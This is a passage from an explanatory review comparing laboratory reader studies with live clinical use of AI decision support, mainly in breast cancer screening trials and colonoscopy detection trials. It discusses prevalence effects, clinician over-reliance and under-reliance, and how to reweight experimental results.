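The clearest difference is prevalence, the share of cases with the disease. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American screening, while targets typically appear in half the trials of a laboratory search task.

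Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the same mammograms at low cancer prevalence in routine screening and at high prevalence in the laboratory. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under invented names, to the normal workload of a hospital screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

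The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic. They also wrongly recalled more healthy women in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance.

This comparison avoids the selection problem in the Australian study, because the participants' clinical decisions did not determine which cases went into the test. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real. They could not vary prevalence alone, because staff would notice if half the women in a clinic suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

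Experiments with people who are not clinicians can more easily separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of the setting. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes one in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. One explanation is that people searching for something rare stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they say they have found it.

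Some evidence from radiologists seems to contradict this. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists interpret the same 30 chest X-rays while expecting different numbers of abnormal ones. A Health Imaging trade report, *Radiology*, quotes the study's conclusion that there was no evidence that these expectations affected experts' interpretative skills. But reading 30 films after being told to expect few abnormal ones is very different from reading films for years and seeing almost no abnormal ones.

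The choice of measure may also matter. Evans and colleagues note that an earlier laboratory experiment on prevalence found no change in the area under the curve. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, went back to a study with 14 readers to check whether prevalence affected their confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues describe the change in ratings as consistent with a shift in the threshold for calling an image abnormal. A radiologist who raises that threshold for every image will recall fewer women, with and without cancer, but still rank the images in the same order. The area under the curve depends only on that order, so a reader study that reports only this measure will not show the shift.

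With a stricter threshold, a radiologist who expects to find nothing should more readily accept a screen with no marks and dismiss a mark. Enriched case sets should therefore understate how often radiologists follow the program when it misses a cancer, and overstate how often they follow it when it marks healthy tissue. They should also understate how often radiologists reject correct marks. Kunar cites an experiment that supports the first prediction. People searched for a letter T among Ls, and a wrong computer cue impaired the search more when the T was rare.

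### Rare errors

The AI in these experiments is also wrong unusually often. Clinicians have reason to check each suggestion if they keep seeing bad ones, but may stop checking after 200 good ones in a row. Laboratory studies should therefore understate how likely clinicians are to rely on any given suggestion, whether it is right or wrong.

The argument assumes that participants notice the errors. In most experiments nobody tells them the right answer, so they may finish a session believing that a program whose advice was wrong 30% of the time did rather well. Some researchers do warn participants in advance, though. Kunar, for example, told hers that a cancer might appear outside the mark or with no mark at all. Planted mistakes may also be cruder than a real program's, which would make wrong advice easier to reject in the laboratory.

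### No consequences, but an audience

Without real consequences, clinicians in a laboratory could rely on AI either more or less than they do at work. At work, fear of missing a cancer could lead a radiologist to act on every mark the program makes, including the wrong ones, or to search each image thoroughly regardless of the marks. Screening programmes also discourage false alarms, which gives readers a reason to dismiss marks. Under Australian standards, for example, readers should recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones.

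Soh and colleagues considered whether these targets had made their readers stricter in the clinic. If they had, specificity should have been lower in the test, where the targets did not apply, but it was almost the same. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real, so consequences do not necessarily make clinicians more accurate.

Participants in an experiment also know that somebody will examine their answers, so they may search more carefully than usual, which would lower over-reliance. But a doctor who has signed up for a study of an AI tool will probably pay attention to its output, even if they would ignore it in routine care. That would raise reliance on both right and wrong advice. The net direction of these effects is again unknown, and the same problem arises in a trial in real clinics if the staff know they are in it.

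### Missing history and earlier images

*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers came across this problem while comparing two screen designs for DoctOral-AI, a prototype that classifies images of mouth lesions as cancer, ulcers or injuries. Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's findings reflect real-world conditions. Ten dental specialists diagnosed a series of lesions from images alone, and in interviews afterwards they objected to the task. "We don't actually work this way," said one senior clinician, who would also have considered the patient's age, smoking and braces.

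A clinician who sees only an image has fewer independent reasons to overrule the AI, so laboratory studies that leave out the patient's history should overstate reliance. But if a tool at work reads the whole patient record and the clinician has two minutes to skim it, the AI has more of the history than the clinician does. Clinicians without the history also do not always rely heavily on the AI. The dental specialists gave its advice a weight of only 0.10 to 0.14, while the GPs in the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, whose information was also restricted, gave it about 0.5.

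For mammograms, the most useful information missing in the laboratory is often the previous mammogram, which shows whether a suspicious area is new. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, earlier studies mostly found that previous mammograms reduce false alarms and leave sensitivity unchanged. In Soh and colleagues' study, readers differed most from their own clinical reports when they had no previous mammograms, although a separate group of five readers worked in that condition. A radiologist who can see that an area marked by the program has looked the same for three years can safely ignore the mark. Test sets without previous mammograms should therefore exaggerate the harm from false marks, but probably have less effect on estimates of the harm from cancers the program misses.

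### Pace, interruptions and fatigue

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that time pressure, interruptions, fatigue and the strain of managing several patients make doctors fall back on mental shortcuts. Written cases usually lack these pressures, so they may understate bias. But they also point out that talking to the patient, examining them and consulting colleagues can interrupt a mistaken line of thought. Theirs is an opinion paper and does not estimate which influence is larger.

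In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants making tumour-cell estimates relied more on the AI during a countdown, which supports the claim about time pressure. The countdown also harmed their performance less when they had the AI than when they worked alone, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the AI's help may be part of the reason. Time pressure at work could therefore both increase reliance on the AI and make it more useful. However, a visible countdown is a poor imitation of a busy clinic because it affects one decision at a time and doesn't include interruptions such as phone calls.

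Fatigue may lead some clinicians to act more often rather than less often. Applied Radiology's *Rate of Breast Imaging Call Backs Differs with Less Experienced, Fatigued Radiologists* describes an analysis of about 97,000 routine examinations at 12 offices in Rhode Island. Less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day when they read 3D mammograms. The analysis was not about AI, but if tired readers become more cautious, they may also act on more of an AI program's false marks.

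Turchi and colleagues suspect that experiments err in the opposite direction. Their specialists expected to consult an AI occasionally, for difficult lesions, and found the rapid series of cases unlike their normal work. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that long uninterrupted runs of decisions encourage complacency. If so, some of the over-reliance in experiments comes from the format. This seems plausible for dentistry, where suspicious lesions are occasional, but less so for breast screening, where radiologists read one image after another. The specialists were also predicting how they would use a tool they did not yet have at work.

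### Order of advice and judgement

Some experiments ask clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Clinicians may then defend that first answer, so these experiments could understate how much they rely on AI in practice, where many tools show their output immediately.

Kunar's experiments support this up to a point. Students with no medical training searched mammograms, and she had copied images of cancers onto 100 in every 1,000. In one experiment, the computer's marks appeared either immediately or after the student had searched alone. Students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched alone first, and they raised no more false alarms. However, the result may not apply to radiologists, who have search habits that the students lacked.

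Knowing that help will come can also affect the first search. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that computer marks would follow treated them as a safety net and covered less of the image in their initial search. In a study of this kind, the unaided first answer is therefore worse than the person's normal unaided work, and researchers who use it as the baseline will overstate the benefit of the AI.

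Turchi and colleagues' interface also required a first diagnosis. One version then revealed information in steps to encourage reflection and reduce over-reliance. The weight of advice instead rose from 0.10 to 0.14, mostly among novices, though with ten participants the rise could easily be chance. One participant said that the second version seemed to have "a machine that thinks", and the slower display may simply have looked more thoughtful. The order of advice and judgement clearly can change reliance, but asking for a first answer may not always reduce it.

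In another of Kunar's experiments, seeing the marks was optional, and students chose to see them in only 34% of trials. Most experiments show the advice to every participant, so they will overstate how much clinicians rely on a tool that requires an extra click at work.

### Feedback

Clinicians at work, like most participants in experiments, often don't find out whether they were right. Miglioretti and colleagues note that many US radiologists read relatively few mammograms and do not carry out the follow-up examinations on women they recall, so they have little chance to learn what happened. Cancer is also rare enough that a screening programme can need years of records to judge one reader's performance.

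Feedback should help clinicians match their reliance on a tool to its real accuracy, if they can interpret the feedback. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians who learned the outcome of every invented patient still trusted a meaningless label. In screening, false marks are also easier to notice than missed cancers. A woman recalled because of a false mark has further tests within weeks, and they show nothing. A cancer that the program and the radiologist both missed may stay hidden until the next screening. Months of feedback at work should therefore make radiologists more sceptical when the program marks an image, but not when it marks nothing.

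### Reweighting a laboratory result

Researchers can correct for one difference between the laboratory and the clinic with simple arithmetic. If an experiment reports the AI's effect separately for each type of case, a hospital can combine those effects according to how common each type is in its own practice:

Expected effect = the sum, over all case types, of (share of cases of that type × effect of the AI in that type).

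Suppose an experiment finds that correct AI advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40 points. These figures are invented, as are the shares of wrong advice below.

| | Effect on accuracy | Share of cases in the test | Share of cases in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +10 points | 76% | 95% |
| AI wrong | −40 points | 24% | 5% |
| Expected overall effect | | −2.0 points | +7.5 points |

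In the test, the gain is 0.76 × 10 = 7.6 points and the loss is 0.24 × 40 = 9.6 points, so the AI appears to make clinicians slightly worse. In the clinic, the gain is 9.5 points and the loss is 2.0, so the AI helps because wrong advice is rarer. The gain and loss are equal when 20% of the advice is wrong.

The effect of AI on clinicians' overall accuracy can depend heavily on how often its advice is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists made 24 classifications, first alone and then with AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. If these figures are percentage points, overall accuracy would not change with 30% wrong advice and would rise by 2.5 points with 5%.

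A single error rate is too coarse for screening, because most of a program's errors may be false marks. If a program checks 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, and misses one of the cancers and marks something in 50 of the healthy women, its advice is wrong for about 5% of all the women but for one in seven of those with cancer. If the effects of +10 points for correct advice and −40 for wrong advice hold for the women with cancer, radiologists' sensitivity rises by (6 × 10 − 1 × 40) ÷ 7 = 2.9 points, less than the 7.5 points in the table. If the program misses two of the seven cancers, sensitivity falls by 4.3 points, even though the advice is still right for about 95% of all the women. Reweighting therefore has to treat women with and without cancer separately, and an experiment that reports only overall accuracy does not provide the numbers needed to do this.

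### When reweighting fails

The formula assumes that clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion the same way whether the program is wrong in one case in four or one in 20. But clinicians have reason to trust a program more when it is rarely wrong. If clinicians at the clinic in the table checked its advice less, and the loss from wrong advice grew from 40 points to 70, the overall benefit would fall from 7.5 points to 6.0. Even a loss of 100 points, the largest possible, would leave a benefit of 4.5 points, so greater over-reliance cannot make this AI harmful overall as long as correct advice still adds 10 points.

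The margin is much smaller for sensitivity. When the program misses one of seven cancers, the benefit disappears once the loss on those cancers reaches 60 points. The gain from correct advice could shrink too. If clinicians paid less attention to all of the AI's output, gains and losses would shrink together, and the AI would have less effect without becoming harmful. It would be worse if they dismissed correct marks but still trusted the AI when it marked nothing, as the research on rare disease predicts. They would then lose much of the benefit, and the harm would remain.

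It is uncertain how much clinicians' reliance on AI changes with its accuracy. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated this with a model based on data about how people rely on AI. Average predicted reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only about 0.08 as the AI's accuracy went from 50% to 90%. Errors still fell, from 41% to 9% for novices on complex tasks. If real clinicians behaved like this, reweighting would be a reasonable approximation. But the result depends on the model's equations, and the simulation stopped at 90% accuracy, so it can't show what happens when a program is wrong once in 100 cases, which is where complacency seems most likely.

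A better test would give clinicians the same cases with different shares of wrong advice and check whether the effect within each type of case stays constant. If it does, the formula is safe to use over the range tested. But when errors are rare, the test needs many cases, a problem Evans and colleagues also faced in studying prevalence. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong, a radiologist would have to read about 2,000 mammograms to encounter 20 wrong suggestions.

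## Did reader studies predict what AI did in breast screening?

Radiologists in breast screening programmes read enough mammograms to observe rare cancers and rare software errors, which are hard to observe in experiments. They have also used software that marks mammograms since the late 1990s, so there is a long history to draw on.

### The first generation of software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and public health insurance covered it by 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

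Reader studies suggested that CAD helped radiologists find more cancers but also led them to recall more healthy women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one were from women who had been given an all-clear but were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but the radiologists recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, a later experiment in which 20 readers assessed 100 cases, 30 of them cancers, sensitivity rose by only about three percentage points.

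In practice, radiologists using CAD made more recalls without finding more cancers. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of US community mammography facilities between 1998 and 2002, in which radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A study published in 2011 found that CAD increased recalls but did not improve sensitivity, and that the invasive cancers radiologists found with it were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it.

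Those were observational studies, and Fenton's covered the first years of CAD, when many radiologists must have been new to it. But the 2003 experiment suggests a likely reason for the missing benefit. CAD marked something in 73 of the 89 healthy women and correctly marked the cancer in 16 other women. Of the women with marks, then, fewer than one in five had a correctly marked cancer. In routine screening, with perhaps five cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than one in 100 would, even if CAD marked every cancer. Radiologists who see so many false marks have good reason to dismiss marks in general, including the few that are right.

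The number of false recalls for each extra cancer found also depends on how common cancer is. Across all the readings in the experiment, CAD led to 58 more cancers found and 118 more healthy women recalled, or about two false recalls per extra cancer. If sensitivity and recalls changed by the same percentages in a population with five cancers per 1,000, there would be about 140 false recalls per extra cancer. The cancers in the test were ones that screening had already missed, so the gain on ordinary cancers could be different. Still, reweighting the results for routine screening would have given reason to worry about recalls.

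Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, acknowledged the debate over whether CAD worked in practice but expected it to become more important if designers dealt with its problems. Newer programs make far fewer false marks. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, counted 0.12 false marks per case from Google's mammography AI, compared with 1.59 for CAD in an earlier UK study.

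### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on the newer programs comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas. According to a caption in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, radiologists first read the images without the marks and then with them.

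*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) later published detection results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists found cancer in 338 women screened with AI and 262 screened without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the rates as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

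Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if it prevents harm later. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

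Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but the interval-cancer rates correspond to only about 11 fewer women with interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Some would have been found in that round, and others might never have caused harm, but detecting a harmless cancer still raises measured sensitivity. However, AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the main concern in overdiagnosis.

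The overall benefit was in the same direction as in the reader studies where AI improved average performance. However, MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, one of which gave most women one reader instead of two, while those reader studies compared the same radiologist with and without AI.

### The German implementation study

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, let radiologists in Germany's screening programme decide whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

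Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The program, Vara, labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of those normal, Vara showed an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer.

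After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists found 0.6 more in-situ cancers and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

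The adjustment mattered because radiologists did not choose at random when to use AI. Some read the mammograms labelled "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, often for practical reasons. Vara's viewer initially couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and annotations did not transfer well between programs for the consensus meeting. As a result, mammograms labelled "normal" made up 59.4% of the AI group but 53.3% of the control group.

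Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the label. Without this correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The correction more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recall. In a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect, the difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain. The detection result is more convincing because detection also rose with AI in the randomised MASAI trial.

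Radiologists in PRAIM also often read without the AI viewer, which most reader studies rule out by design. Every site had the viewer, but first and second radiologists used it for only about 40% of their roughly 924,000 readings. Researchers could easily have overlooked the missing zoom controls even in an experiment that made the AI optional.

### How a good result can hide over-reliance

MASAI and PRAIM both evaluated a whole workflow. In MASAI, AI influenced how many people read each mammogram, and in PRAIM, a second radiologist could correct the first. A better result for the workflow therefore doesn't show that individual radiologists resist wrong advice from AI.

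A rough calculation shows that the Swedish trial, MASAI, could have found more cancers with AI even if radiologists relied on it too much. Radiologists in the control group found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian analysis, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave about 13% of screen-detected cancers a score below 10. At that rate, about 0.65 of the 5.0 cancers would have scored below 10. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, when the program missed cancers that readers would have found alone, the readers missed 45% of them. If the same happened in MASAI, radiologists would miss about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women that they would have found without AI. If AI also helped them find another 1.7 per 1,000, the net gain would still be the 1.4 seen in the trial.

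The calculation counts any score below 10 as a missed cancer, which is too pessimistic because the program may still have marked the right area. But it explains how a laboratory study can find a severe effect even when a trial has favourable results.

### Mammograms labelled normal

PRAIM comes closer to measuring the losses directly because Vara assessed every woman's mammogram, including those in the control group. Researchers can therefore compare how many cancers radiologists found among mammograms labelled "normal" when reporting with and without AI.

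| Mammograms labelled "normal" in PRAIM | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. This 45% shortfall matches the one in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, though surely by coincidence. The counts are small and unadjusted, and chance could plausibly explain the difference. The way radiologists switched software could also explain it, because one who noticed something suspicious in a mammogram labelled "normal" might have submitted the report through the usual viewer, which could have moved that cancer into the control group.

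The recall figures also suggest that radiologists did not simply stop looking. They overruled the label thousands of times and recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group. But those extra recalls may reflect which radiologists used AI, because the AI group had a higher unadjusted recall rate overall.

If the shortfall was real, it amounted to about 16 missed cancers among 260,739 women, far fewer than the 204 that radiologists found after accepting safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would have missed those 204 without the alerts. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. The loss was small mainly because Vara rarely labelled a detectable cancer "normal", whereas Taib and colleagues had chosen their cases to include many such misses.

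Reading times are harder to interpret. Radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal", 30 seconds on those with no label and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net. They may have hurried because of the "normal" label, but these were also the easiest images, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times for radiologists working without AI. They suggest that the label may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias, but the same bias could also prevent necessary ones.

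### Flags that radiologists dismiss

Radiologists in live screening often decide not to recall women flagged by AI. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI program each assessed every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions according to which of the three had flagged the mammogram.

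Discussion led to recall for 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. But 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The pattern was similar with two flags. Among women flagged by two radiologists, 57.2% were recalled, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. Among women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, 38.6% were recalled, and 25% of those recalled had cancer.

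AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' view that radiologists relied differently on flags from AI and flags from colleagues, and that women flagged by AI may be recalled too rarely. The high cancer rate after AI flags fits this view, but the rate would also be high if the consensus group were good at picking the few AI flags that deserved attention. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how many of the 1,800 women not recalled after an AI-only flag later turned out to have cancer.

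GEMINI, an evaluation in Scotland, gives more detail about why readers dismiss AI flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,889 women at NHS Grampian in 2023. Readers completed normal double reading without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, two or three readers reviewed her mammogram again, this time seeing the AI's marks.

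This happened for 1,345 women. Readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those had cancer. These 11 cancers added 10.4% to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of the 11 women had already gone to arbitration, where readers decided against recall before seeing the AI's opinion. Readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. They saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram in 53.6% of the dismissed cases, and judged the marked area benign in another 30.2%.

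Readers accepted safety-net alerts more often in PRAIM, agreeing with 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw. However, only half of the women whose alerts were accepted were then recalled after the consensus meeting.

| AI flags that readers had not raised themselves | Flags shown | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 (9.1%) |
| ScreenTrustCAD: Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (1.0%) |
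| GEMINI: de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (0.8%) |

The different thresholds probably explain much of the contrast. Only 1.5% of mammograms triggered Vara's safety net, while the AI in GEMINI flagged 14.6%. In another evaluation, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, the AI flagged 13.6% of 9,547 cases for recall and readers recalled 3.2%. Recalling every woman flagged at that rate would overwhelm a screening service. Readers seem to give AI flags more weight when there are fewer of them, although the cancer counts in the table partly depend on how many women the readers recalled.

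These results don't contradict the laboratory finding of strong over-reliance, because that finding concerned cancers the program failed to mark. False marks did little visible harm to the performance of the experienced readers Taib and colleagues tested, and experienced readers in live programmes also reject most marks they disagree with. The re-reading studies suggested that when cancer is rare, readers are less willing to believe a mark and more willing to accept the absence of one. Evidence from consensus meetings fits the first effect well, but the evidence for the second comes from just 45 cancers in PRAIM.

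### A reader study that resembled the clinic

A reader study can reproduce this scepticism if it uses AI in the same role. Warren and colleagues took past mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader's decision with one from Google's AI. When a centre's rules required arbitration, pairs of readers made the final decision using their normal procedure, with earlier images where available. The 22 readers completed 8,732 arbitrations, including those for a comparison arm with two human readers.

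Most of these women were healthy, as in routine screening, and they had been followed for 39 months, so the researchers could check whether AI flagged cancers that screening had missed. Before arbitration, one reader with AI flagged 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, which reduced AI's advantage from 17 percentage points to 2.9.

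The readers overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had flagged, but they also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 wrong recalls. Researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so readers had reason to dismiss the marks even though the women had cancer. In another 24, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

Simulations that leave out arbitrators' behaviour can be much too optimistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased cancer detection by 17.7%. When people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.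 The two analyses used different women, so human behaviour doesn't explain the whole gap, but the 93 cancers on which arbitrators overruled the AI suggest that it explains a good part.

Arbitration also reduces the time that AI saves. In the study by Warren and colleagues, AI cut the number of initial readings by 46% after allowing for mammograms it could not process, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Overall reading time fell by an estimated 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* concluded that even halving screen reading in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms and carry out other tests.

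### Problems that appear only in live use

Some differences between experiments and routine care are technical and unrelated to trust. In GEMINI, a software session that timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity prevented the AI from receiving the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. The AI also excluded 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. When researchers ran Google's AI at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and its thresholds needed recalibration. A reader study that starts with suitable images and a calibrated AI measures the benefit only for women whose mammograms the AI reads as intended.

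Taking part in a live evaluation may also change how readers work. Routine double reading in GEMINI found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, while the recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that readers may have performed better because they knew about the evaluation, although differences in cancer incidence and screening delays during the pandemic could also explain the change.

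Like clinicians, researchers who run live studies may not learn for years about a missed cancer or a correct AI flag that radiologists dismissed.

Interval cancers can eventually fill part of this gap if researchers match them to the AI's original output and the readers' decisions. A cancer that appears where radiologists dismissed a mark would be evidence of under-reliance. A cancer visible in a mammogram that the AI labelled "normal" could reflect over-reliance, but researchers would have to compare these readers with unaided ones to know whether the label caused the miss. Once they have two to three years of follow-up, Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the safety-net alerts that radiologists rejected.

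## Do the effects seen in colonoscopy trials last in routine practice?

Colonoscopy gives researchers results much sooner than breast screening does, because the doctor removes suspicious growths during the examination and a pathologist identifies them soon afterwards. Researchers have therefore tested AI for colonoscopy in dozens of randomised trials with real patients. The main question is whether the benefit in those trials also appears, and lasts, in routine practice.

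During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later.

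Detection programs analyse the video while the endoscopist works. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) tested one called EndoMind in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. It copies the camera signal, checks the frames with a neural network trained on more than 506,000 labelled images, and draws a blue box on the screen around anything it classifies as a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it. The program can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist never exposed.

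These programs suit randomised trials because staff can switch them on or off for each patient and because adenomas are common. Lux and colleagues calculated that 1,070 patients would be enough to detect a rise in the detection rate from 25% to 34%. By comparison, MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, enrolled more than 100,000 women.

### Larger gains in trials than in practice

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. The gain was smaller in the 22 studies that reported advanced growths, the ones closest to cancer (12.7% with AI, 11.5% without). According to Lux and colleagues, the meta-analysis rated its own evidence as very low certainty because of bias in the trials, inconsistent results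 and signs that negative trials had gone unpublished.

Studies of routine use have mostly found smaller effects than the trials did. An outpatient unit at Stanford tried the AI program GI Genius for three months. The detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the unit did not keep the program. Lux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of real-world studies that found a gain of less than 1%.

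Their own trial took place in five private practices in Germany, where private practices perform most screening colonoscopies. Between November 2021 and November 2022, ten endoscopists, who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, examined 914 patients. The program ran during every examination but displayed its boxes only for patients in the AI group. The endoscopists found adenomas in 34.5% of patients in that group and 32.9% of the others.

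The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −4.5 to 7.7 points, so the trial is compatible with no benefit or with nearly the whole gain in the pooled trials. Lux and colleagues had planned for a 9-point gain and a lower starting rate, and they lost a sixth centre because its video and reports did not match. They estimate that a trial would need more than 6,000 patients per group to test a difference as small as the one they observed.

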